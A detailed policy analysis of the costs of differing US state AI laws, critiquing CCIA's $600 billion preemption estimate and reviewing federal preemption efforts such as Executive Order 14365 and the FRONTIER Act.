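A state AI law can cost a company money in three ways. The company must pay to comply with the law. It pays more if another state's law on the same subject differs. It may also pay to prepare for rules that never take effect, or delay a product until it knows what the rules will be.

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants in ten states, and the notices that one state requires cost it $20,000 a year. A national law with the same requirement would cost it the same amount. If all ten states have such a rule and one procedure satisfies them all, the company still pays about $20,000. If each state requires a separate procedure, the cost could approach $200,000, with the extra $180,000 due to differences between the state laws. The company would also have to pay lawyers to follow new bills in ten legislatures.

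Fragmentation causes only the costs that come from differences between state laws and from uncertainty. A national standard could lower the cost of complying with a rule only by requiring less. It would also reduce uncertainty but not end it, because Congress can change the law too.

### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known figure in this debate comes from CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, who published it in November 2025, when Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would save the federal government that amount from 2026 through 2035. The figure does not measure what companies spend on compliance. Wagener wanted Congress to count the saving when it weighs the budget effects of preemption, and noted that the money could pay for a $2,500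 check to every adult citizen.

About $39 billion of the total comes from cheaper federal contracts:

1. The federal government spends about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years.
2. Workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive, according to CCIA's own research.
3. Uniform rules raise the use of AI at contractors by 20 percent.
4. Multiplying 15 percent by 20 percent gives a productivity gain of 3 percent, or $39 billion, which competition forces contractors to pass on to the government.

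Wagener offers no evidence for the 20 percent figure. His calculation is also correct only if AI use rises by 20 percentage points. If half of contractors' workers already use AI and that number grows by 20 percent, the share rises from 50 to 60 percent. The productivity gain is then 1.5 percent, and the saving is $19.5 billion.

The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US gross domestic product (GDP) by 1.5 percent by 2035. He spreads the gain evenly, so GDP is 0.15 percent higher in 2026, 0.30 percent higher in 2027 and so on. The federal government collects about 17.3 percent of GDP, which gives this formula for the *n*th year:

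Extra revenue = 17.3% × (0.15% × *n*) × forecast GDP

Forecast GDP for 2035, the tenth year, is $43.9 trillion. AI adds $659 billion to it, and the government collects $114 billion of that. That revenue totals $561 billion over all ten years.

The arithmetic is right, but the calculation credits preemption with AI's entire effect on the economy. Penn Wharton forecast the effect of generative AI and did not estimate the effect of preemption. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the forecast combines how far 784 occupations could be automated with an adoption path based on earlier technologies such as the web. Wagener's figure would be correct only if AI added nothing to GDP through 2035 without preemption by Congress.

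Wagener himself claims only that adoption would "likely slow significantly" without preemption, which would push most of the benefits, but not all of them, beyond the ten years. Penn Wharton also tentatively estimated that generative AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same period. CCIA thus expects preemption alone to save 50% more than Penn Wharton expects from the technology.

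The Congressional Budget Office also expects gains from AI without preemption. In February 2026, when no federal law overrode state AI rules, it projected that AI would make productivity grow 0.1 percentage point faster over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. That forecast already includes some of AI's effect, so adding the whole effect to it would count part of it twice.

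The table repeats CCIA's calculation with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Tax revenue | Contract savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA's original: all of AI's effect on GDP depends on preemption | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| Half of the effect depends on preemption | $281 billion | $39 billion | $320 billion |
| Preemption makes the effect 20 percent larger | $112 billion | $39 billion | $151 billion |
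| State laws delay the effect by one year | $97 billion | $39 billion | $136 billion |
| Preemption raises AI use, and with it the effect on GDP, by 5 percent | $28 billion | $10 billion | $38 billion |
| Preemption doesn't change the use of AI | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The third row uses the 20 percent that Wagener assumes for contractors, so applying that assumption consistently would cut the total by three quarters. None of the rows is a forecast, because the result depends almost entirely on how much preemption would speed up the use of AI, which Wagener did not estimate.

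The total depends heavily on the assumed growth rate and the method. His earlier version, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), estimated a saving of up to $269 billion, including $204 billion in tax revenue. It assumed that AI would raise growth by 0.4 percentage points a year, compared with 0.15 points in the November version. But it counted the same $120 billion of extra GDP every year, whereas the November version let each year's gain build on the last. Using the May growth rate with the November method would give about $1.5 trillion in revenue.

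CCIA used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect on GDP, Penn Wharton's $660 billion a year. The other three ranged from $2.9 trillion to $5.3 trillion. CCIA's estimate is therefore conservative about AI's effect on GDP, but not about the effect of preemption.

A small slowdown could still be expensive if AI transforms the economy. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports a Yale team's finding that federal revenue in 2030 would change little if AI raises growth slowly, but would increase by $216 billion if growth is rapid. If state laws reduced the rapid-growth gain by a tenth, the government would lose more than $20 billion that year. AI could also change federal spending, for example on defense and on people who live longer, according to Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*. CCIA's estimate leaves out these effects.

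### How often the laws would conflict

CCIA bases its forecast of a slowdown on the idea that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws". The average comes from 131 laws in a National Conference of State Legislatures database last updated on 10 July 2025, not from MultiState's list.

Many of those laws could not conflict with another state's rules. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) used a language model, with human checks, to classify the bills in the same organization's database. They found that 61.7 percent were regulatory, but that one in four was purely procedural, such as a bill to set up a task force or order a report. A study group in Ohio, for example, places no duty on a company that follows California's rules. Hayden found that only 12 percent of enacted laws had rules specific to developers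 or deployers, which also suggests that many could not conflict.

CCIA also warns that a contractor could have to certify one model for California and another for New York. Those states' frontier AI laws don't require this, since one set of safety documents can largely satisfy both. The warning is more plausible for products that make decisions about people, where the states' procedures differ more.

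### California's official estimates

California has published the most detailed official figures on the cost of an AI-related rule. The figures are for a package of privacy regulations on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions, such as software rejecting a loan application without human involvement. The state initially estimated that the package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, attributed $0.8 billion of this to notices and opt-outs for automated decisions.

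The agency then narrowed the draft's rules on automated decisions to cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant decisions. This and similar changes cut the projected first-year cost by about $2.25 billion, or 64 percent, according to the National Law Review.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lowers the estimated ten-year cost of the whole package from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Cybersecurity audits account for 71 percent of the new total. The rules on automated decisions account for 9 percent, or $448 million, and apply to an estimated 5,233 firms. That is about $86,000 per firm over ten years, or $8,600 a year.

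These figures depend heavily on the agency's judgment. The agency used its "knowledge and expertise" to estimate that one in ten businesses would have to follow the automated-decision rules. Part of the saving came from correcting an assumption about what businesses already do, not from reducing their duties.

Business groups think the estimates are too low. CalChamber argued that the first one undercounted the affected businesses, and pointed out that it covered wages and payments to contractors but not how businesses and consumers would respond to the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* argues that the automated-decision rules would cost much more than the $143 million the agency had cited, because they would still cover AI systems and many leading developers operate in California.

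The California Department of Finance (2024) generally accepted the first estimate's method but questioned some of the results. The agency had called a 5.5 percent fall in statewide investment in 2027 "small", and the department asked it to explain why investment would change so much.

The agency expects the package to bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, all from avoided cybercrime losses and none from the rules on automated decisions. The estimate calls for caution because the agency raised it from $186 billion even as it weakened the rules, although a later ten-year window may explain part of the increase. In an earlier document, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) also listed reduced discrimination as a benefit, but it has not put a dollar value on it.

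California's figures mostly measure the cost of having a rule. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, a standard state form, has a line for any extra cost caused by differences between state and federal rules, where the agency entered "none". The form has no line for the cost of differences between California's rules and those of other states, which is the cost CCIA complains about.

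The agency tried to reduce that cost. A business can reuse a risk assessment it wrote for another state's law if it adds anything else California requires, and the agency modeled its example on Colorado's privacy rules. It also gave businesses 30 days to hand over a risk assessment on request, partly because Colorado does. States can therefore remove some duplication without Congress if their agencies coordinate.

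### Evidence from Europe

Estimates for the European Union's AI Act are often larger. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) cites earlier work that puts a compliance assessment at €7,500 per AI system, or up to 17 percent of a project's total cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites a cost of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance. The 17 percent and €400,000 figures are upper limits, so they don't describe a typical company. They also measure the cost of a single EU-wide law, not of differing laws.

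The EU's privacy law has been in force long enough for economists to measure its effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study that found it reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1 percent. Another found that companies stored 26 percent less data but their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small part of total cost. Small firms bore more of the burden. An AI company might be hurt more than the average firm, since data is a larger part of its business.

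State laws on data breaches are closer to the problem CCIA describes, because every state has one and their deadlines and definitions differ. But these laws apply only after a company has lost data, and the company can adapt one notice for several states. A chatbot law, by contrast, can affect every conversation. Mallinson, a scholar at Pennsylvania State University, uses self-driving vehicles to illustrate fragmented state policy on AI. Differences matter more for these vehicles, since different rules may apply to a car when it crosses a state line.

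### Startups

Differing laws could burden startups most, because much of the compliance work is the same whatever a company's size. Engine argues that startups' main problem is the inconsistency between rules, rather than any single rule. A startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Engine adds that startups in areas such as health care, insurance and employment are still regulated despite the retreat from broad AI laws, because their duties now come from narrower rules that vary by state and industry.

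A startup that has to change its product for one state must take engineers away from basic development, according to Andreessen Horowitz's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*. A large company can assign the work to a few of its many engineers. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, concludes that differing state laws are a manageable expense for the largest companies and give them an advantage over new competitors.

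Some politicians have accepted the argument that regulation is harder on smaller firms. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* reports that when Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a broad AI bill in 2025, he said it would be "especially onerous" for firms without large legal departments. However, he objected to the burden of one state's bill, not to differences between states.

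In its most alarming example, Engine reports that Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to do things such as simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and that people can sue for $150,000. If the law is as broad as Engine describes, it threatens any company that builds chatbots. That threat comes from the severity of one law, not from differences among state laws, and preemption would help those companies by removing the restriction.

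Engine also points to a new Oregon chatbot law that lets individuals sue, and warns of bad-faith claims against small companies. Engine explains clearly how differing laws could hurt a startup, but gives no figures for what any startup has spent on compliance. Engine and Andreessen Horowitz both have an interest in lighter regulation. Their account is plausible, but it isn't enough to estimate the cost to the whole economy.

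### The cost of not knowing

Kara Lowe, who heads the KC Tech Council, a Kansas City technology group, complained to S&P Global Market Intelligence that it is unclear what will happen, calling it "just a noisy space."

Colorado shows how such uncertainty can cost money. The state postponed its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, then replaced it less than seven weeks before the new start date. Employers that had started their impact assessments early had paid for work the new law doesn't require, while those that had waited had risked missing the deadline. *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026), a note to employers from the law firm Proskauer, says the original law had worried them since it passed.

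Polis called the 2025 special session partly to reduce the law's effect on Colorado's budget, which faced a $750 million shortfall, according to Ghavi, Katsuki and Glucksman in *Colorado Delays Enforcement of AI Act*. In August 2025 the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, warned that the law could push businesses elsewhere, Broadband Breakfast reported in *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025). The venture capitalist Adam Burrows later called the law's replacement "a massive improvement", according to the news site PYMNTS.

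These statements show that people who know the state's economy took the risk seriously, but they are not evidence that companies left. Colorado ranked fifth among states for venture capital in 2024, the year it passed the law, according to the Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank. That ranking doesn't show the law was harmless, since the law had not yet taken effect.

Opponents of the Colorado law added to the uncertainty by lobbying against it and challenging it in court. They may have saved companies money by defeating duties they considered harmful, but until the outcome was known, companies in Colorado knew even less about which rules to prepare for. Each new attempt in Congress to override state laws adds to the uncertainty in the same way.

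### Do state laws slow investment or adoption?

In *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Levine (2025) considers what the country might give up if states regulate AI heavily. Levine draws on existing research about regulation and innovation to argue for restraint. That research gives reason to expect some cost, but it can't show how large the effect of the new AI laws has been.

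A simple comparison of states doesn't suggest that regulation has had a large effect on AI use so far. The District of Columbia, Utah, California, New York and Virginia use Anthropic's Claude the most relative to their populations, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), and California and New York are also among the most active regulators. But the data predate most of the laws that now place duties on companies. Richer states also tend to use Claude more. A state with 1 percent higher GDP per person scores 1.8 percent higher on the report's index of use, on average, although income explains less than half of the variation between states.

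A better test would follow the same states over time. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) sets out such a design for a narrower question, whether state laws reduce the use of AI-generated content by candidates. It compares candidates who ran after their state's law took effect with earlier candidates in that state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. It also adjusts for differences such as party, funding and incumbency. Applied to businesses, the design would look like this:

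AI use in a state and year = state effect + year effect + *β* × (1 if a law is in force, otherwise 0) + other factors

The state effect captures lasting differences between states, such as California's large technology industry, and the year effect captures changes across the whole country, such as the release of better models. *β* estimates the effect of the law after accounting for both.

Even this design would have trouble measuring the effects of AI laws. If a company follows California's rules everywhere, the law also changes its business in Texas, so a comparison between the two states would miss part of the effect. Legislators may also be more likely to act where AI use is already growing fast, which would make regulation look better for adoption than it is. Many of the laws are also too new for their effects to show up in the data.

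### Exemptions, national compliance and avoided harm

Legislators can regulate AI and still limit the burden on small companies. The heaviest duties in the frontier laws start at $500 million in revenue, and SB 1119 delays its chatbot audits for companies below that level. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this approach because identical duties burden small firms more than large ones.

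Thresholds don't always exempt small businesses. California's privacy rules apply to businesses with more than about $28 million in annual revenue, and to smaller ones that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households. A free app can reach that number long before it makes much money. The agency estimates that 6,915 to 27,659 of the 52,326 businesses covered, or 13% to 53%, are small.

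Companies can also limit the cost of differing laws by following the strictest one everywhere. If the strictest of ten states requires a procedure that costs $30,000 and the others would accept one that costs $20,000, the company in the earlier example pays $30,000 instead of $200,000. Thierer objects that this lets one state regulate the whole country, but it also keeps the cost from growing with every new law.

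Following the strictest state's rule everywhere works best for paperwork. It can't help where two laws contradict each other, and it is costly where the strictest rule makes a product less attractive. A chatbot company could apply California's default limit of one hour per session to children in every state, but it might lose young users to competitors in the states without a limit.

CCIA's $600 billion estimate also does not subtract the value of the harm that state laws prevent. California's rules on automated decisions will cost businesses about $45 million a year. If, for illustration, a wrongful decision costs a person an average of $10,000 in lost wages or other losses, the rules would offset their cost by preventing about 4,500 wrongful decisions a year in a state of about 39 million people. The agency that wrote the rules did not estimate how many they would prevent.

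## Whether federal law will replace state law

Only Congress can provide the national approach that CCIA asks for, and it has not yet done so. Since 2025, Republican leaders have twice tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to a larger bill. President Trump has issued an order against such laws, and a bipartisan pair of House members has written two proposals that would override some of them.

### The moratorium and the defense bill

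In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation to a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate, arguing that state regulation would hold back the market. State attorneys general objected, and more than 260 state legislators called the ban "reckless", according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

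On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Fewer senators oppose preemption than the vote suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the ban was sure to fail. But the vote shows that a long ban, with no federal rules to replace the state laws, had too little support in either party.

Republicans tried again that November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, sought support for adding a similar ban to the annual defense bill, and Trump endorsed the idea. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "a poison pill", an addition that could sink the bill. Congress passed the defense bill without the ban.

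### What the executive order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law, but an executive order is only an instruction to federal agencies. It can override a state law only if Congress has given the president that power, which it has not done for AI. The order therefore relies on what agencies can already do:

- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that are not "minimally burdensome". It can win only if a judge finds that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.
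- **Money.** States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to certain funds from BEAD, the federal broadband program. These *non-deployment* funds are the money left after a state has paid to build its networks.
- **Agency rules.** The order asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
- **Legislation.** White House advisers were to recommend a federal law to Congress.

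The privacy group EPIC contends that neither a president nor an agency can override state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. EPIC is right about the president, but a federal agency's regulation can override state law where Congress has given the agency authority over the subject.

The order exempts child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. These exemptions limit only what the White House may propose to Congress. They don't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, although they make such a suit seem unlikely.

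The Justice Department's clearest action against a state AI law is its support for xAI's suit in Colorado, which led only to a pause in enforcement.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a similar proposal to withhold broadband money before the order did, but Quinlan reported four months later that it had yet to materialize. In July 2026, Scott Babwah Brennen wrote in Tech Policy Press that the order had directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding the money, but he named no state that had lost any. If the department did withhold funds, states could argue in court that it had added a condition Congress never wrote into the broadband program.

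### Two House proposals

The White House followed on 20 March 2026 with its legislative framework, a set of recommendations with no legal force. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act.

The draft House bill would have created federal duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

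Readers of the draft disagreed about whether it would override the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes it could override all three, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it would not override such laws. DLA Piper's reading fits the quoted wording better, because a ban on *enforcing* laws about AI development would also apply to laws already in force.

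Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and would trade away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing. Her second claim is overstated, because the draft contained federal duties and did not override generally applicable state laws. DLA Piper expected state laws on companion chatbots to remain in force too.

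Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unlike the June draft, it set no time limit on preemption. (Keith reports Fiefia's complaint about a three-year freeze as a criticism of this bill, but the three years come from the June draft.)

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

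- disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risks, including test results
- audits and other checks of that work by outsiders
- reports to government about safety and security incidents

States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own agencies, and apply general laws that don't target AI developers.

"New" duties could be those that a state adds after the federal act, or those that federal law doesn't already impose. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. All three predate the bill, so the sponsors evidently wanted to reach existing laws, but a court might read the text differently.

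### What the FRONTIER Act would and wouldn't replace

The FRONTIER Act would have left most of the laws in CCIA's overview in place, even with its original Section 9(b). The children's chatbot rules in SB 1119 fall under the exception for minors. California's content label and digital replica rules do not concern catastrophic risk. The bill would mainly have displaced the frontier laws, which already resemble one another more than most state AI laws do. Companies would still have faced different state rules on chatbots, hiring software and pricing.

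In return, the federal duties would have been stricter than any state's. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas state laws largely let developers decide what their frameworks contain. The largest developers would also need ongoing assessments by a licensed *independent verification organization*. To pass, a model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a much harder standard to meet than showing that the company followed its own plan.

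If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed on a new finding, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for violations. No state has given its officials comparable power over frontier models.

States would keep a role in enforcement, since their attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue under the federal act. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued. But the bill would make licensed verification organizations immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, including suits under state law. Victims could sue them only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

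A gap in the bill could matter more than these powers. The federal duties apply only to developers that have trained models using more than 10^26 operations, but Section 9(b) protects *any* AI developer from state rules in the three areas. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. If California responded to the recent gains in efficiency by lowering its own threshold to 10^25, the federal bill could block the change without covering the additional models itself.

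Section 9(b) also leaves some room for stronger state action, because the bill would more clearly stop a state from requiring a safety plan than from setting a safety standard. For example, a rule requiring developers to protect model weights to a specified standard isn't a disclosure, an outside check or an incident report, so the clause doesn't expressly forbid it. A court could still find that such a rule conflicted with the rest of the federal act.

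### Anthropic's draft and Trahan's floor

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a license. The government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before it could block a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act first and face court review later.

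Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. After critics objected, Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The company has supported some state safety rules, so it may not have intended a broad override. But federal courts apply the words Congress enacts, so an imprecise preemption clause could override state laws that its supporters meant to keep.

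Trahan changed her bill on 19 November, when she published the summary that makes Section 9(b) a federal minimum that states can exceed. She promised to release the full text, according to Targeted News Service, but had not done so when Broadband Breakfast reported on the bill ten days later.

Congress will have to settle in the full text how to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal act and therefore survives. Reporting deadlines are easy to compare, but laws that cover different companies are harder, since each may protect the public where the other does not. If Congress leaves the question open, companies and states will have to ask the courts.

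### Illinois's audit in three situations

Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year, has spent $4 billion on AI over the past three years, and has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. Illinois will require this company to hire an independent auditor from 1 January 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar annual audit, starting a year after enactment. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the outcomes would be as follows.

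| | Federal ceiling | Federal floor | No federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit from January 2028 | Illinois could not enforce it | Yes, if it is more protective | Yes |
| Federal audit from July 2028 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who could enforce an audit | US attorney general, and Illinois's if it opted in | The same officials, plus Illinois under its own law | Illinois attorney general |
| Could Illinois later require a stricter audit? | No | Yes | Yes |

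The company probably wouldn't need two separate audits under a federal floor. The Illinois audit is somewhat broader, but the state accepts compliance with federal rules that require an equivalent one. Even if the state decided that the federal audit wasn't equivalent, one auditor could do most of the work for both.

Whether federal law sets a ceiling on state requirements or a floor that states can exceed would make little difference to this company's first few audits. It would matter more later, if Illinois found that auditors were approving weak safety plans and wanted the auditors to test the models directly. A ceiling would leave that decision to federal officials.

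The choice would immediately affect a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI in three years. Illinois would require an audit if the company had trained a frontier model. The federal bill would not, because its audit requirement starts at $1 billion in spending over three years. If the federal law were a ceiling, the company would not have to undergo an audit.

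Conversely, the federal audit would cover a young company with $100 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending, which falls below the Illinois revenue threshold. The federal bill is better suited to covering well-funded companies that build powerful models before they have much to sell.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

Companies can also challenge state AI laws without any help from Congress. The *dormant Commerce Clause* is a limit on state power that courts have inferred from Congress's power to regulate trade between states. Perault and Ramaswamy apply it to AI in roughly these steps:

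1. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, so states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law.
2. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case, a burden is unconstitutional if it is "clearly excessive" compared with the law's local benefits.
3. A state also may not control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders.
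4. State laws on AI development impose much of their cost outside the state, and small developers have few ways to avoid it.
5. The local benefits are doubtful, because audits and risk assessments may draw attention away from more common safety problems.
6. Some of these laws are therefore open to constitutional challenge.

Courts broadly accept the first two steps, though three justices wanted to abandon the *Pike* test in 2023. A Supreme Court decision that year makes the rest of the argument harder to defend.

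In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, farmers challenged California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so most of the cost of changing farms fell outside the state. The Supreme Court still upheld the law. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have effects beyond the state's borders, which greatly weakens the third step.

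In the lead opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that farmers could change all their operations, keep separate pigs for the California market, or stop selling there. They could also pass on at least some of the cost to customers. He reasoned that a law is not unconstitutional just because it disrupts some producers' preferred methods.

Four justices, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, took the burden more seriously. They noted an estimated cost increase of 9.2 percent, or $290 million to $348 million in total, and the effect on farmers who might never sell in California. They would have sent the case back to a lower court to consider whether the burden was excessive. Perault and Ramaswamy incorrectly write that these four would have invalidated the law.

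Perault and Ramaswamy's best reply is that an AI developer has fewer choices than a pig farmer, who can divide a herd. This argument would be persuasive against a law that required a separate version of the model, but the frontier laws mostly require documents, reports and audits. The revenue threshold in these laws also makes them weak evidence of an excessive burden on startups.

The argument is stronger against AB 1018, a 2025 California proposal that would have required developers to evaluate whether their systems had different effects on different groups. Perault and Ramaswamy note that nothing in the bill limited it to models developed or sold in California. A court might still read such a limit into it, since courts often presume that a state statute doesn't apply to conduct unconnected to the state. Their other two examples are out of date because, since they wrote, New York has rewritten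 the RAISE Act and Colorado has replaced its 2024 law.

Courts can still use the doctrine to invalidate a state law. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law that controlled the price of insulin in sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside the state. A duty to publish a safety plan is less intrusive because it doesn't set the terms of out-of-state sales. A state law that dictated how developers train models used in other states would be closer to the Minnesota case.

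Congress could largely remove this constitutional risk by setting federal minimum standards that clearly authorize stronger state laws. The dormant Commerce Clause protects Congress's own authority, so companies would then struggle to argue that those state laws intruded on federal power.

### Did federal pressure change what states enacted?

Brennen thinks the executive order may have influenced state legislators in two ways. Fewer states had enacted AI laws by July 2026 than a year earlier, and legislators did more on child safety and data centers, which the order exempts. But the total number of AI laws fell by only about a tenth, so if the order discouraged legislators, it did not discourage most of them.

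The move toward exempted subjects is weaker evidence than it seems. Lawsuits over children's deaths gave legislators a strong reason to pass chatbot laws anyway. States had enacted 28 data center laws by July 2026, compared with 27 a year earlier. The laws did become more restrictive, but rising electricity costs explain that more simply than the White House exemption does.

States also passed laws on subjects that the order did not exempt, such as health insurance in Iowa and pricing in Nebraska. If states had been choosing subjects out of fear of the order, these laws would be surprising, especially from the president's own party.

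If the threat to broadband funding worked, states with more of that money at stake should have been less likely to pass AI laws. As of 1 July, states with a 2026 AI law had an average of $742.2 million in broadband funding, compared with $920.9 million for states without one. The difference fits that pattern, but much of it is due to California's very large share of the money.

Once California is counted as having a law, the average broadband allocation is about $780 million for states with a law and $874 million for states without one. (Brennen swaps these two figures, but that is inconsistent with his earlier averages.) Reclassifying California alone cuts the gap from about $179 million to $94 million. The comparison is also imprecise because it uses each state's whole allocation, while the order puts only the non-deployment part at risk.

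Individual bills give better evidence. White House opposition very probably helped defeat HB 286 in Utah, but Illinois legislators passed stronger duties despite the order. Pressure from Trump seems to work best when legislators belong to his party and the White House singles out a particular bill, and neither condition applied in Illinois.

Federal pressure may also have discouraged legislators from introducing some bills, which wouldn't appear in a count of laws. But repeated threats of preemption could encourage states to act quickly, before Congress stops them. No one can reliably quantify the effect without knowing what legislators would have done otherwise.

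The federal government has not always opposed controls on frontier models. According to Brennen, by July the Trump administration had restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced ones on national security grounds. Its dispute with the states is therefore at least partly about who should control these releases.

### Congress after the November elections

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and will take over in January. It predicts that the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state AI laws.

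The current Congress has done little to finish its own AI bills. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

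The elections improve the chances of a floor relative to a ceiling. Trahan will be in the House majority and sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, the main committee for her bill. She switched to a floor just over two weeks after the elections, although the timing alone doesn't prove the results caused it.

But a Democratic majority can't enact a floor by itself. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump can also veto what Congress passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He has asked for a federal standard that "supersedes all states", which a floor would not do. Trump might sign a ceiling, but Democratic leaders could decline to bring it to a vote. A compromise could combine a floor on some subjects with a ceiling on others, or give companies a narrow override of state law in exchange for strong federal audits.

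CCIA has not made clear whether it would accept a floor. Broadband Breakfast raised that question before the panel on 1 December and also asked what industry would trade for preemption. In Keith's account of the discussion, Schruers called for a harmonized standard that companies could follow in all 50 states but did not directly answer the question about a floor. CCIA was also not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in July praising the FRONTIER Act, even though the bill then contained a ceiling.

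A federal minimum would meet CCIA's request only if states rarely went beyond it. Schruers also worries that states will define AI products differently, which a federal minimum might not prevent. If Butler is right that a strong federal law would become the common standard, CCIA might have to choose between strict federal duties and continued differences between states.
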